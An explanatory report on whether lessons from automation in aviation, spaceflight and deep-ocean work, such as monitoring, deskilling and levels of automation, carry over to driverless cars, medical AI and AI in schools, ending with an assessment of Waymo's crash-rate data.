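# Do the lessons of automation in aviation, spaceflight and the deep ocean apply to autonomous cars, health care and education?

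## How people work with automated systems

Automation means having a machine do work that a person would otherwise do, including making some of the decisions about what to do next. It tends to change the person's job from doing a task to setting up a machine and watching it do the task, and seldom removes the person altogether. Airlines, space agencies and ocean scientists have lived with this change for decades, and psychologists have studied it since about 1950. Drivers, doctors and pupils now seem to be going through a similar change, but how far the older lessons apply to them is an open question.

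Before the aircraft moves, one pilot types the route and the aircraft's weight into the flight management computer, which holds the plan for the whole trip, and the other pilot checks the entries. The crew then taxis and takes off by hand. US rules forbid using the autopilot below 500 feet on the way up unless the airline has specific permission, according to the US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Above that height, a pilot switches on the autopilot, which holds the heading and altitude, while the auto-throttle adjusts engine power to keep the speed. Both take their targets from the flight management computer. If a controller on the ground asks for a different heading, the pilot dials it in on a panel and the autopilot turns the aircraft. Pilots make most landings by hand, though many airliners can land automatically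 in fog. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimates that crews use automation for 90 percent of flight time.

That leaves two pilots with fairly little steering to do. The "pilot flying" controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The other used to be called the "pilot not flying". In 2003 the FAA pressed for "pilot monitoring" instead because, according to the ACT ARC (an advisory committee on airline training), it thought a title should describe what someone is doing. The pilot monitoring watches the flight path and the automation's settings, and cross-checks the pilot flying.

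Older airliners carried a flight engineer. When airliners stopped carrying one, the two remaining pilots took over the tasks that had not been automated, including take-off calculations and emergency checklists, according to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of US regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers. Pilots told the group about long stretches with very little to do. But when a controller changes the runway, or takes the aircraft off a complicated route and then puts it back on, the crew has to reprogram the computer and check the entries while flying. The group concluded that a highly automated airliner may be easier to fly than its predecessors in normal conditions but is sometimes harder to fly when something unusual happens.

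### Supervisory control and scales of automation

For most of the flight, these pilots exercise supervisory control, which means that they set goals for an automated system, watch it and step in when needed. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on the idea in the 1970s for use with undersea machines. One of their robot arms could take a nut off a bolt. The operator guided the arm to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered a short program that told the arm to grip the nut, turn it half a circle and pull. If the arm met more than a set force as it pulled, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and repeated the steps. The operator could take control at any time by pulling on the control stick. A person working this way plans, programs, watches and interrupts the machine instead of doing the task by hand.

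Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-step scale for how much of a decision the computer takes over. In substance it runs:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer displays all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
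7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It acts on its own and takes no account of the person.

Carmakers use a different scale, which has six levels. It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International.

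| Level | Name | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and steps in at once |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
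| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does all the driving in set conditions and reaches a safe stop unaided | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does all the driving wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

Most people use "partial automation" to mean Level 2. A driverless car, which does all the driving within set conditions and has no human driver on board, is Level 4. SAE International's 2021 revision of the levels clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for people who support a car remotely (*SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021).

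Sheridan's scale and the SAE levels do not line up because they measure different things. Sheridan's steps describe who makes a single decision and what the person is told about it, while the SAE levels describe how the driver and the car share the driving over a stretch of road. A Level 2 car continually adjusts its steering without the driver's approval, which puts it at step 7 or above on Sheridan's scale, yet SAE ranks it low because the driver still has to supervise everything. Automatic emergency braking also acts without the driver's approval, but SAE leaves it out of the levels because it intervenes for a moment and does not drive. A program that suggests a diagnosis fits at step 4 and has no SAE equivalent. The SAE levels also describe the role a designer intends for the person, whatever the person actually does. Someone who stops watching the road while cruise control holds the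 speed is still the driver by SAE International's definition.

Many researchers have turned against such scales, or at least against treating them as a series of ordered steps. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and trained crews on them, but later gave them up because pilots switch the autopilot, the auto-throttle and other systems on and off separately, in combinations that have no natural order.

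A scale of who does what also treats the work as a fixed amount to be divided between people and machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, warned that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. They also split the single scale into four, for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Canellas and Haga (2020), who come from research on aviation and military automation, make a similar criticism of Level 2 cars in *Unsafe At Any Level*. They argue that the driver is left with whatever duties the engineers could not automate, with no guarantee that a person can do the resulting job. They compare the driver to someone on a two-person team who never sees the instructions, has to finish the job without notice if the other member fails, and takes all the blame.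 They also cite Sheridan's 2018 remark that the levels were never a prescription for design.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) re-examined a review of 18 experiments that had seemed to show that the level of automation predicts how well people perform. Only four of the 18 included participants who weren't students. In those four and Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with nuclear plant operators, most of the correlations between level of automation and performance, workload or awareness were zero. Five experiments are too few to show that the level makes no difference, but they show how little is known about its effect on skilled people in complicated jobs.

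The levels of automation are still useful as vocabulary, and the SAE standard is, by its own terms, not a specification. The harm comes from assuming that a higher level means a better machine. The historian David Mindell thinks the best level is usually below the highest.

### The fields where the lessons began

Of the three fields where people learned these lessons at first hand, aviation has the longest record. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic autopilot in 1914, and in the 1980s flight management computers helped make the two-pilot crew standard on large airliners. The pilots are licensed professionals who train in simulators and take regular tests. They work in pairs, and air traffic controllers keep other aircraft out of their way.

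Spacecraft needed automation from the start, because events could happen too fast for a human pilot to respond and because many spacecraft had no crew. On the Apollo missions, a computer flew most of the descent to the Moon, but on all six landings the commander took partial manual control near the surface. Space Shuttle crews used a robot arm to release and retrieve satellites. Because a radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, a rover there receives its instructions in batches and carries them out on its own. The operators are sometimes astronauts with years of training, but far more often they are large teams on the ground.

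At first, people went into the deep ocean themselves, as divers or in crewed submersibles, and commercial diving in the North Sea killed an alarming number of divers. Remotely operated vehicles, which a pilot on a ship controls through a cable, need no pressure hull or life support for a crew, so they cost less and risk nobody. Vehicles without a cable took longer to develop. Verplank reported in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* that in the late 1970s they could only follow simple preprogrammed paths or home in on a target. They now survey the seabed on their own for hours or days, while engineers and scientists plan the dives and study the data.

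### The fields that might borrow them

Two different kinds of automated car are on the road in 2026. The first is the private car with partial automation, which is now common. The person supervising it is an amateur who passed a driving test years ago and has probably never had a lesson on the system. Level 3 automation is still rare, although Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022. The second kind is the driverless taxi, which carries paying passengers in several cities. Waymo's are the best known in the United States. When a driverless taxi meets a situation it cannot resolve, a distant employee can offer remote assistance, which means sending advice without driving the car.

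Most medical AI advises clinicians, who then decide what to do. For example, software marks a suspicious patch on a scan or warns that a patient may be developing sepsis. Doctors also use language models to draft notes and suggest diagnoses. A few systems make the decision themselves, such as IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and returns a result without a specialist looking at the image. The users of medical AI are trained professionals, as in aviation, but they often spend only a small part of their day using the software.

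In schools, the person using the AI is usually the learner. Some pupils use tutoring programs such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, which its designers meant to give hints and withhold answers. Others use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which can write a whole essay for them. Teachers set essays so that pupils will learn by writing them, not because anyone needs the essays, so theories about operators and machines don't fit education well.

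### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of the later thinking about people and automation starts from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper on industrial control rooms. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and therefore automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators monitor the automation and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

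Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. When experienced operators move a plant from one state to another, they make few adjustments and its output settles smoothly at the new level. Novices overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Someone who has spent years watching the automation may have become a novice again. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work, which demands more skill than normal operation did. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing in the last few minutes. Those who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to act on an alarm at once has no time to do so.

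Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to monitor an automated system effectively. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Worse, operators are supposed to judge whether the computer is right, even though it was installed because it does the job better than they do. It often makes decisions faster, and from more variables, than anyone can follow.

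Bainbridge suggested, among other things, that operators spend part of every shift controlling the system by hand or, if that wasn't possible, practice in a simulator. The last of her ironies is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. In 1983 the skills of the first generation of operators partly hid this problem. They had run their plants by hand before the computers came and still relied on that experience, which their successors would never have had the chance to gain.

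Bainbridge argued from examples and earlier studies, and did not measure how fast skills fade or how often a bored operator misses a fault. Bainbridge also recognized that automation can just shut down where doing so is simple and cheap, and that the serious problems arise in systems that cannot stop, such as an aircraft in flight. A car can often pull over, so the argument may apply less strongly to cars.

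Even so, researchers have applied Bainbridge's paper to work far from the control room. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, used it to interpret more than 120 articles, along with Reddit discussions, in which designers of apps and websites talked about generative AI. Most were pleased to hand over repetitive work. Some worried about losing their skills, and some doubted that the tools saved any time once they had checked the output. Bainbridge raised similar worries, but these are the designers' opinions, and nobody tested their skills.

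Research since 1983 has produced findings on adoption, monitoring and skill. Adoption covers whether people use an automated system at all and how much they hand over to it. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present through the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process back to manual. Monitoring covers how well people watch a machine that usually works and how well they take back control from it. Skill covers what happens to abilities people no longer use, and whether beginners who start with the machine ever acquire them.

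## What it takes for a lesson to carry over

Much of the research on adoption, monitoring and skill comes from cockpits and control rooms, so applying it to a commuter or a schoolchild requires justification. In this report, the source fields are aviation, spaceflight and deep-ocean work, where people learned the lessons, and the target fields are autonomous cars, health care and education. A finding transfers if it holds in a target field as well as in the source field it came from.

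The argument for transfer has three premises:

1. A practice had a certain effect in the source field.
2. It had that effect through some mechanism, which needs certain conditions.
3. The target field has those conditions.

If all three are true, the same effect is likely in the target field, but not certain, because something else there could cancel it out.

### How each premise can fail

A lesson may be wrong about what caused the effect. Many aviation lessons come from accidents, and people misremember accidents. *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (Norman, 2016) introduced a paper on the dangers of partial automation by Stephen Casner, Edwin Hutchins and Norman. As one example, they had written that the crew and the automation "fought for control" of an Airbus A320 that flew into trees at a French air show in 1988. John Lauber, a former member of the US National Transportation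 Safety Board, told them that this was wrong. The captain had deliberately flown so low and with so little energy that the aircraft could not clear the trees. Norman apologised for repeating a rumour and added that the paper's conclusions did not depend on the example. That seems fair, but anyone who had concluded from this crash that pilots lose fights with autopilots had drawn the wrong lesson.

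In *From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire*, Stanton and Marsden used the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife to illustrate how skills fade in automated work, because the investigators partly blamed one captain's lack of recent experience on airline routes. But that captain had flown few routes because he was a training officer, not because an autopilot had taken over the flying.

Laboratory findings are also limited, because some of what passes for knowledge about pilots comes from studies of students. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reviewed research on automation complacency, which means checking a system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant because it usually works. Researchers developed one questionnaire on people's tendency towards complacency with 139 undergraduates and then gave it to 175 more. Another experiment used 40 undergraduates. The review also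 includes a study of pilots, a third of whom kept using an automated aid in a simple computer task for the whole time it was failing. The student findings may be easier to apply to cars, since a student at an unfamiliar screen has about as much training on the machine as the typical driver. Even within aviation, Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* still poses the question of whether a reputation for reliability makes pilots complacent.

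Even when an effect is real, people may be wrong about what causes it. Stanton, in *Driving Automation and Autonomy*, describes experiments suggesting that a person's supply of attention shrinks when a task demands little, and takes time to grow back. The traditional view is that the supply is fixed, so automation should leave a driver with more attention for the road. If the supply does shrink, a driver with nothing to do may be slower to step in than one with a side task, and a designer who held the traditional view would borrow the wrong remedy.

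Howick and Aronson, who write about evidence in medicine, list further problems with reasoning from mechanisms. People seldom understand a mechanism completely, it may not work the same way outside the laboratory, and it sometimes behaves paradoxically. They also cite what philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. To be sure that drivers meet all the conditions, researchers would have to study drivers so closely that they could measure the effect in drivers directly and would not need the evidence from pilots. *Extrapolation of causal effects*, a paper on evidence for public policy, makes the same objection to econometricians' methods for carrying results from one population to another.

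This circularity matters less when there is nothing to measure yet. In the 1990s, nobody could study ordinary people in cars that steered themselves, so aviation's record was some of the best evidence available. By 2026 millions of people have driven such cars, and a lesson from aviation is now mainly a hypothesis to test against evidence from those drivers. Pupils took up chatbots only a few years ago, so there has been less time to gather evidence in schools, and lessons from other fields are more useful there.

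### Conditions on which the fields differ

The remaining objection is that the target field lacks a condition the mechanism needs. The table lists six conditions that often matter. Some entries, especially those on feedback in hospitals and schools, are inferences from how people organise the work, not measurements.

| Condition | Airliner | Car with partial automation | Medical AI | AI in schools |
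|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available to respond | Often minutes at cruising height, seconds near the ground | Often a second or two | Minutes or days for a scan, seconds in an operating theatre | Hours or days |
| How orderly the environment is | Controllers keep aircraft apart, and crews may not start an approach below set weather minimums | Fairly orderly on a motorway, much less so in a town | Patients vary, and so does the course of a disease | The curriculum is fixed, but pupils can ask a general-purpose assistant anything |
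| Selection and training of operators | Licensed professionals who train on that type of aircraft and take regular tests | Anyone with a driving licence, usually with no training on the system | Trained professionals, often with little training on the AI | Pupils who have yet to learn the skill |
| A second person who cross-checks | The pilot monitoring | Seldom anyone | Sometimes a colleague | A teacher, once the work is finished |
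| Speed and clarity of feedback | Fast, though crews can misread the displays | Fast for bad steering, absent for a lapse of attention that happens to do no harm | Often slow: a radiologist may never hear about a missed tumour | Sometimes misleading: a pupil can get a good mark for a chatbot's essay |
| Whether the machine has stated limits | Yes, such as a maximum crosswind for automatic landing | Yes, in a manual that the driver may not have read | Yes for many single-purpose devices, but nothing comparable for language models | Nothing comparable for general-purpose assistants |

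The first column would be different for spaceflight and the deep ocean. Running a Mars rover, for example, is closer in pace to reading medical scans than to flying an airliner.

The last row may be the hardest to change. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system when the crosswind exceeds its certified maximum. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues contrast this with language models, which can give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. They say it is an open question whether engineers can build comparable limits into such models.

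Warnings tend to carry over more easily than remedies, because a condition missing from the new field can make a harm more likely and a remedy harder to apply. In *Driving aviation forward*, Banks, Plant and Stanton discuss mode confusion, a false belief about what an automated system is currently set to do. They reason that if highly trained and closely regulated pilots still suffer from it, drivers with no training on their systems will too. Training protects against mode confusion, so its absence makes the problem more likely. Cross-checking, a remedy, needs a second qualified person, and a driver alone in a car has nobody to do it.

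The target field must also contain whatever causes the harm. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes a study that counted the possible paths through the automation of four Boeing models. The transitions between modes had extremely high counts, and they were also the ones pilots found troublesome. If complexity is what confuses pilots, a driver whose system is either on or off should have less trouble with mode confusion, with or without training. A driver whose car has several overlapping assistance features is in a position closer to the pilot's.

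### Predictions for cars

Writing in 1996, Stanton and Marsden assumed that carmakers were following aviation's example, reviewed aviation's record of accidents and research, and warned of four problems. Automation would deliver less than people expected, for instance by making easy driving boring and hard driving harder. Drivers would lose trust in equipment that kept failing, and would use reliable equipment in conditions it was never meant for. Their driving skills would fade. Poor design would lead them into mistakes, including mode confusion.

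They also conceded that while airlines need automation to operate, there was little evidence that drivers were anywhere near overload except in unusual circumstances. If automation was meant only for those circumstances, they wrote, it "does not clearly follow the aviation model".

About twenty years later, Banks and colleagues judged that all four problems "appear to have come to fruition". Stanton agreed in the editorial on driving automation, citing a Tesla that hit a lorry's trailer in 2016 and an Uber car that hit a woman with a bicycle. This verdict is too generous. One of the judges had made the predictions, and two crashes can show that a problem occurs but not how common it is. The Tesla crash does fit the warning about over-dependence, since the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. But neither crash is evidence that drivers' skills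 have faded. The warning about reliability was also hard to get wrong, because either distrust of the automation or too much trust in it would have confirmed the warning.

The evidence is better for the narrower claim that automation reduces both drivers' workload and their readiness to step in. Stanton cites a 1997 simulator experiment that found both effects and that researchers have repeated many times.

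Casner, Hutchins and Norman based their argument on Bainbridge's point that people are bad at monitoring automation. On the road, people rarely need to intervene; in 2014 the United States had about one death for every 100 million miles driven. Norman has long argued that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the person has almost nothing to do but must still be ready to take over. He grants that a pilot at cruising altitude has time to work out what has gone wrong and a driver may not, which he considers a reason to worry more about cars.

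*Lessons Lost*, from the non-profit US research organisation MITRE, introduces seven reviews by Valerie Gawron of aviation research and accident analyses from 1970 to 2000. Gawron feared that this knowledge would disappear as a generation of engineers retired, and the introduction proposes applying it to self-driving cars, buses and shuttles. But the review that sets out guidelines recommends the lessons for autonomous aviation systems, and Gawron adds that people must know more about human performance in automated systems before they can make the best use of the technology. The lessons may also apply to cars, but the guidelines do not test whether they do.

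Lessons might also carry over in the opposite direction. In *Driving automation*, Young, Stanton and Harris looked to aviation for ideas about designing cars, and Banks and colleagues argue that aviation can now learn from cars. The old debate in aviation was between automation that can overrule the pilot, which people associate with Airbus, and automation that the pilot can always overrule, which they associate with Boeing. Cars use both kinds. A lane-keeping system nudges the steering but gives way if the driver resists, while emergency braking acts by itself. Driving researchers have become interested in a third option, shared control, in which the person and the machine work on the task together and either can change how much each does. Banks and colleagues think this would suit pilots, who are still essential to a flight and need to keep their skills. They admit that shared control has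 not eliminated drivers' over-trust in automation, and they report no trial of their own with pilots. Their proposal depends on the same three premises, with cars as the source field.

### The dispute over medicine

Doctors were debating aviation's lessons well before the current wave of AI, mostly those about teamwork and procedures. In *Counterheroism, Common Knowledge, and Ergonomics*, Lewis, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2011) argued that hospitals had already successfully adopted many airline safety measures, and looked for more that they could adopt.

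Rogers (2011), an anaesthetist and flying instructor, argued forcefully against the analogy in *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*. Two pilots who have never met can cross-check each other because both are fully qualified and standard procedures define their roles. An operating theatre has more people, with mixed skills, who come and go, and junior staff may be afraid to question a senior surgeon. Pilots fly only the aircraft they have trained on, and they don't fly if the weather or equipment is below standard. Doctors often have to treat a patient who is already dying. They also learn from emergencies in a way that pilots cannot. Only a few patients whose airway becomes blocked after surgery need a breathing tube put back in, and a doctor has to have seen a fair number of blocked airways to know which patients do. Rogers still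 thought some things would transfer well, including aviation's practice of publishing first-hand accounts of near misses.

Gaba (2011), in *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation*, replied that the analogy works where the mental work is similar. Anaesthetists and intensive-care doctors work much as pilots do: their patients' condition changes quickly, they diagnose and treat at the same time, and they rely heavily on machines. A response to Gaba under the same title objected that health care has fairly few sequences of tightly linked steps that people can rehearse. Most care comes from loosely coordinated groups of nurses and doctors, especially as populations age.

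Gaba's reply seems right, but it means that medicine can't be treated as a single field, because each specialty has to meet the conditions separately. Gaba's list of specialties does not include radiology, though reading scans is a major use of medical AI. However, AI has weakened one of Rogers's objections. Rogers pointed out that pilots seldom have to diagnose a fault, because the aircraft's computers display what is wrong and what to do about it. A doctor whose software suggests the diagnosis is in a similar position and can go wrong in similar ways.

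The more recent advocates claim less. Ong and colleagues, a group of eye doctors and Lufthansa flight-safety staff writing in 2026, say their parallels are "not intended as a blueprint, but as a source of transferable principles". They concede that patients vary while aircraft are standardised, that patients make decisions while passengers are mostly passive, and that aviation has better-funded central safety bodies. An essay on the patient-safety site of AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, adds that American health care has no counterpart to the bodies that investigate air accidents and regulate airlines. *Aviation and healthcare* (2015) describes the British government's decision to set up a patient-safety investigation service on the aviation model.

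Principles are easier to defend than a blueprint, but they leave more questions open. Ong and colleagues go on to make five proposals for training and testing clinicians. A hospital cannot work out from a principle such as "keep up your unaided skills" how many unaided cases a doctor needs each month; somebody has to study doctors to find that out.

In the opinion piece *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, the psychiatrist Lazarus (2026) rejects the comparison between medical AI and automatic landing altogether, because a landing system has a fixed runway, whereas patients and doctors may disagree about the goal of care. This is a good objection to handing over a patient's whole care to AI. It is a weaker objection to a program that looks for polyps in the bowel, because that target is nearly as definite as a runway.

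### A finding about pilots applied to three people

One finding from aviation is that pilots who leave the flying to the autopilot get worse at flying by hand. This is an example of deskilling, in which people lose a skill they once had because automation has removed the practice. If the finding is correct and lack of practice is the cause, it applies only where a person has already learned the skill, a machine performs the same task, and the person gets too little practice elsewhere to make up for the lost practice.

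A driver with partial automation meets the first two conditions but often not the third. Someone who lets the car steer on the motorway still drives through town and parks by hand, so their everyday steering skills should hold up fairly well. The lesson would apply more strongly to a driver whose car did nearly all the driving and handed back control only in difficult moments.

Whether AI reduces a radiologist's practice depends on how the work is arranged. A radiologist who studies each scan before seeing the software's marks gets as much practice as ever, but one who sees the marks first, or never sees the scans the software considers normal, gets less. The nearest evidence that Ong and colleagues cite concerns endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera. Among those who regularly worked with AI, the rate of finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, was 6 percentage points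 lower once the AI was gone. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop, and the finding may not apply to radiologists, who read finished images rather than steer a camera.

The pupil does not meet the first condition, because a child who has a chatbot write every essay never had the ability to write one and so cannot lose it. The likely harm is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the task during training. Ong and colleagues cite evidence that learners who use AI tools end up with shallower knowledge than those who direct their own learning, which suggests that the worry is real, but never-skilling needs a different remedy from skill loss. Airlines encourage pilots to switch off the autopilot on quiet flights in good weather to maintain their flying skills. Switching off the chatbot now and then would not be enough for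 a pupil who has yet to learn to write and still needs someone to teach them.

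## Whether automation leads to full autonomy

Lessons about monitoring machines and keeping up skills matter only while people still have a part in the work. If automated systems generally end up running without people, these lessons will apply to cars and hospitals only for a few years of transition. David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT, argues that automated systems rarely reach that point.

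Mindell (2015), in *Our Robots, Ourselves*, found that engineers repeatedly promised spacecraft, undersea vehicles and aircraft that would work alone, but the most useful ones worked closely with people. He told IEEE Spectrum that human judgment tempered the autonomy in every one of the book's 30 to 40 examples. He thinks designers should aim for the "perfect five", the middle of Sheridan's ten-step scale, where a person can switch the automation on when it helps.

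Mindell has spent 25 years as an engineer in undersea robotics and more than 1,000 hours flying aircraft. He also has a commercial interest in the idea, since he founded Humatics, a company that develops technology for robots that work around people.

### The Moon, the seabed and the airliner

Early plans for the Apollo missions treated the astronauts as passengers, according to MIT News' *Robots and us*. The astronauts objected and ended up with a large part in the landing. *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned* (Ragsdale, 2019) describes how they and the computer divided the work. The computer flew the first part of the descent, slowing the lunar module from about 5,560 feet per second at 50,000 feet to 450 feet per second at 7,300 feet. It then tilted the craft so the crew could see where they were heading. From that point the commander could move the landing site by nudging a joystick,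 and the computer would steer for the new spot.

For the last few hundred feet, the designers offered the commander a choice of three programs. One landed the craft automatically. Another left everything to the commander, including the throttle, but NASA abandoned it before Apollo 11 because it proved too much work for one person in simulations. In the third, the commander tilted the craft to control its movement over the ground and used a switch to change the rate of descent by one foot per second per click. The computer worked the throttle to hold that rate. All six crews landed with this compromise, and NASA eventually deleted the other two programs to free memory.

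The Apollo 11 landing best supports Mindell's thesis. A navigation error had carried the craft about four miles past its target, and it was descending towards a steep-walled crater surrounded by boulders the size of cars. Neil Armstrong took over the steering at about 700 feet, flew across the crater and landed with about 40 seconds of propellant left. Ragsdale thinks the craft would probably have crashed under automatic control.

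The other five landings are weaker evidence. None of those crews had a large navigation error, and nobody ever tried the automatic program, so it is unknown how well it would have worked. Automatic landing on the Moon was possible, since Apollo 12 landed a short walk from Surveyor 3, an uncrewed probe that had landed two and a half years earlier. But Apollo's computer could not detect craters, while the commander, who was on board anyway, could see them through the window.

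Mindell also concludes from Apollo that the most automated machine isn't necessarily the most advanced. Soviet spacecraft of the period were more automated than NASA's, mainly because their computers were less advanced. NASA's digital computer was flexible enough that a person could share the flying.

Undersea vehicles differ mainly in how much contact people have with them. A crewed submersible such as Alvin, which scientists have used since the 1960s, takes a pilot and two observers to the seabed, but only for several hours at a time and at some risk. A remotely operated vehicle sends live video up its cable to people on the ship, who can work in shifts to follow a dive for days, but the ship has to stay close overhead. A vehicle without a cable can roam more freely, but radio waves hardly travel through seawater, so people communicate with it by sound, which carries very little data.

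Mindell found that submersibles work better with even a little contact with people, so better communications made it less useful to send a vehicle off on its own. For decades, engineers had expected fully automated vehicles to be the next step forward. A vehicle out of contact follows its plan to the end. If a sensor fails in the first hour, nobody finds out until the vehicle surfaces, and the ship has wasted a day. If the vehicle crosses a plume of warm water, it keeps going. A few numbers a minute, giving position, depth and temperature, are enough for someone on the ship to notice the problem or the plume, and a short command can send the vehicle back for a closer look.

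How much a vehicle gains from contact with people depends heavily on what it is for. Explorers change their plans as they find things, so contact helps them a great deal. A taxi passenger normally knows the destination before getting in, so a driverless car should gain much less from contact, except when something goes wrong.

On airliners, Mindell says that engineers worked out decades ago how to make an aircraft take off, avoid bad weather and land by itself, but had barely begun to work out how to do so in crowded airspace, over people's heads and at a busy airport. He says pilots constantly make small corrections and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers. This is plausible but hard to measure. Pilots also make errors of their own, so the safety benefit of keeping them is the number of accidents they prevent minus the number they cause, and nobody records the accidents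 they prevent.

### Two forecasts about driverless cars

In 2015 Google was developing a car with no driver, and Mindell predicted that this would not be the most successful kind of automated car. He argued that the car would have to identify every nearby object correctly, have perfectly up-to-date maps and avoid all software glitches. He saw no evidence that removing human judgment made driving safer, and he warned that even tiny flaws, multiplied by all the driving people do, could cause thousands of deaths. He also thought people would not want to hand something as basic as driving to a big, opaque corporation. He expected fully driverless vehicles to find niches in controlled places such as college campuses, military bases and Disney World.

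Christopher Hart, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reached a similar view from accident investigation. In *Driverless Motor Vehicles* (2021), he argued that airliners will keep their pilots for the foreseeable future because designers cannot satisfactorily answer what happens if the automation fails or if it meets circumstances they did not anticipate.

Hart considers unanticipated circumstances a much more likely problem than a failure of automation. He knows of no US commercial aviation accident that investigators have blamed on such a failure, leaving aside the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which he attributes to inadequate design. But in several accidents, the automation worked as intended in a situation its designers had not imagined. His main example is the airliner that lost both engines to a bird strike in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River. Just before it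 touched the water, the pilots tried to raise the nose to soften the impact. A feature they didn't know about, which damped a slow up-and-down oscillation, stopped the nose from rising as far as they wanted. The aircraft hit the water harder than they expected, which let water in and caused the only significant injury.

The example supports keeping pilots, because these two had never trained for a water landing and everyone aboard still survived. In a driverless car with no steering wheel or pedals, nobody inside could do the same. Hart notes that carmakers' usual solutions, pulling over or stopping in the lane, are not always the safest.

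Arguments against full autonomy tend to merge three claims: that it is impossible, that it is less useful than a machine working with a person, and that people will not accept it. Evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others. Apollo, for example, is evidence about usefulness, but it can't show that automatic landing was impossible, because Surveyor had already done it. Driverless cars could be extremely safe and still fail commercially if people refused to ride in them. Mindell argues mostly about usefulness and adds a prediction about acceptance. Hart concludes that the public probably won't accept driverless cars for widespread use until designers can answer his two questions. He also comes close to claiming that full autonomy is impossible when he says that nobody can realistically program a car for everything it might meet on 4 million miles of US road.

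### Driverless cars in 2026

Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In February 2026 it had 3,000 vehicles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week, the company reported in *Advice, not control* (2026). By May it provided 500,000 a week, according to the Miami Herald. So a fully driverless service is possible on ordinary city streets, at least within the conditions the company sets. No car can yet drive itself everywhere a person could, which would be Level 5 on the SAE scale.

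Mindell's question about who had demonstrated a safer driverless car also has an answer now. Waymo compared its first 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, with human drivers' record in the same areas. Its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused any injury and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that US law requires it to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses crashes that police recorded in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. On this basis, Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3.77. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate by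 between 65 percent (Los Angeles) and 90 percent (San Francisco). This range is mostly due to differences in the human rate, since Waymo's stays between about 0.5 and 0.9 in every city.

Although it is reasonable to be wary of a company's assessment of its own product, anyone can download the data. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) also published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, when the total was 56.7 million miles. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

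The comparison has other, more important limits. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so it does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober and attentive driver. Waymo has not adjusted for time of day, and none of its main cities gets much snow. At the usual national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance, which is too few to compare deaths separately. The human figures leave out freeways, so the 82 percent figure applies only to city streets.

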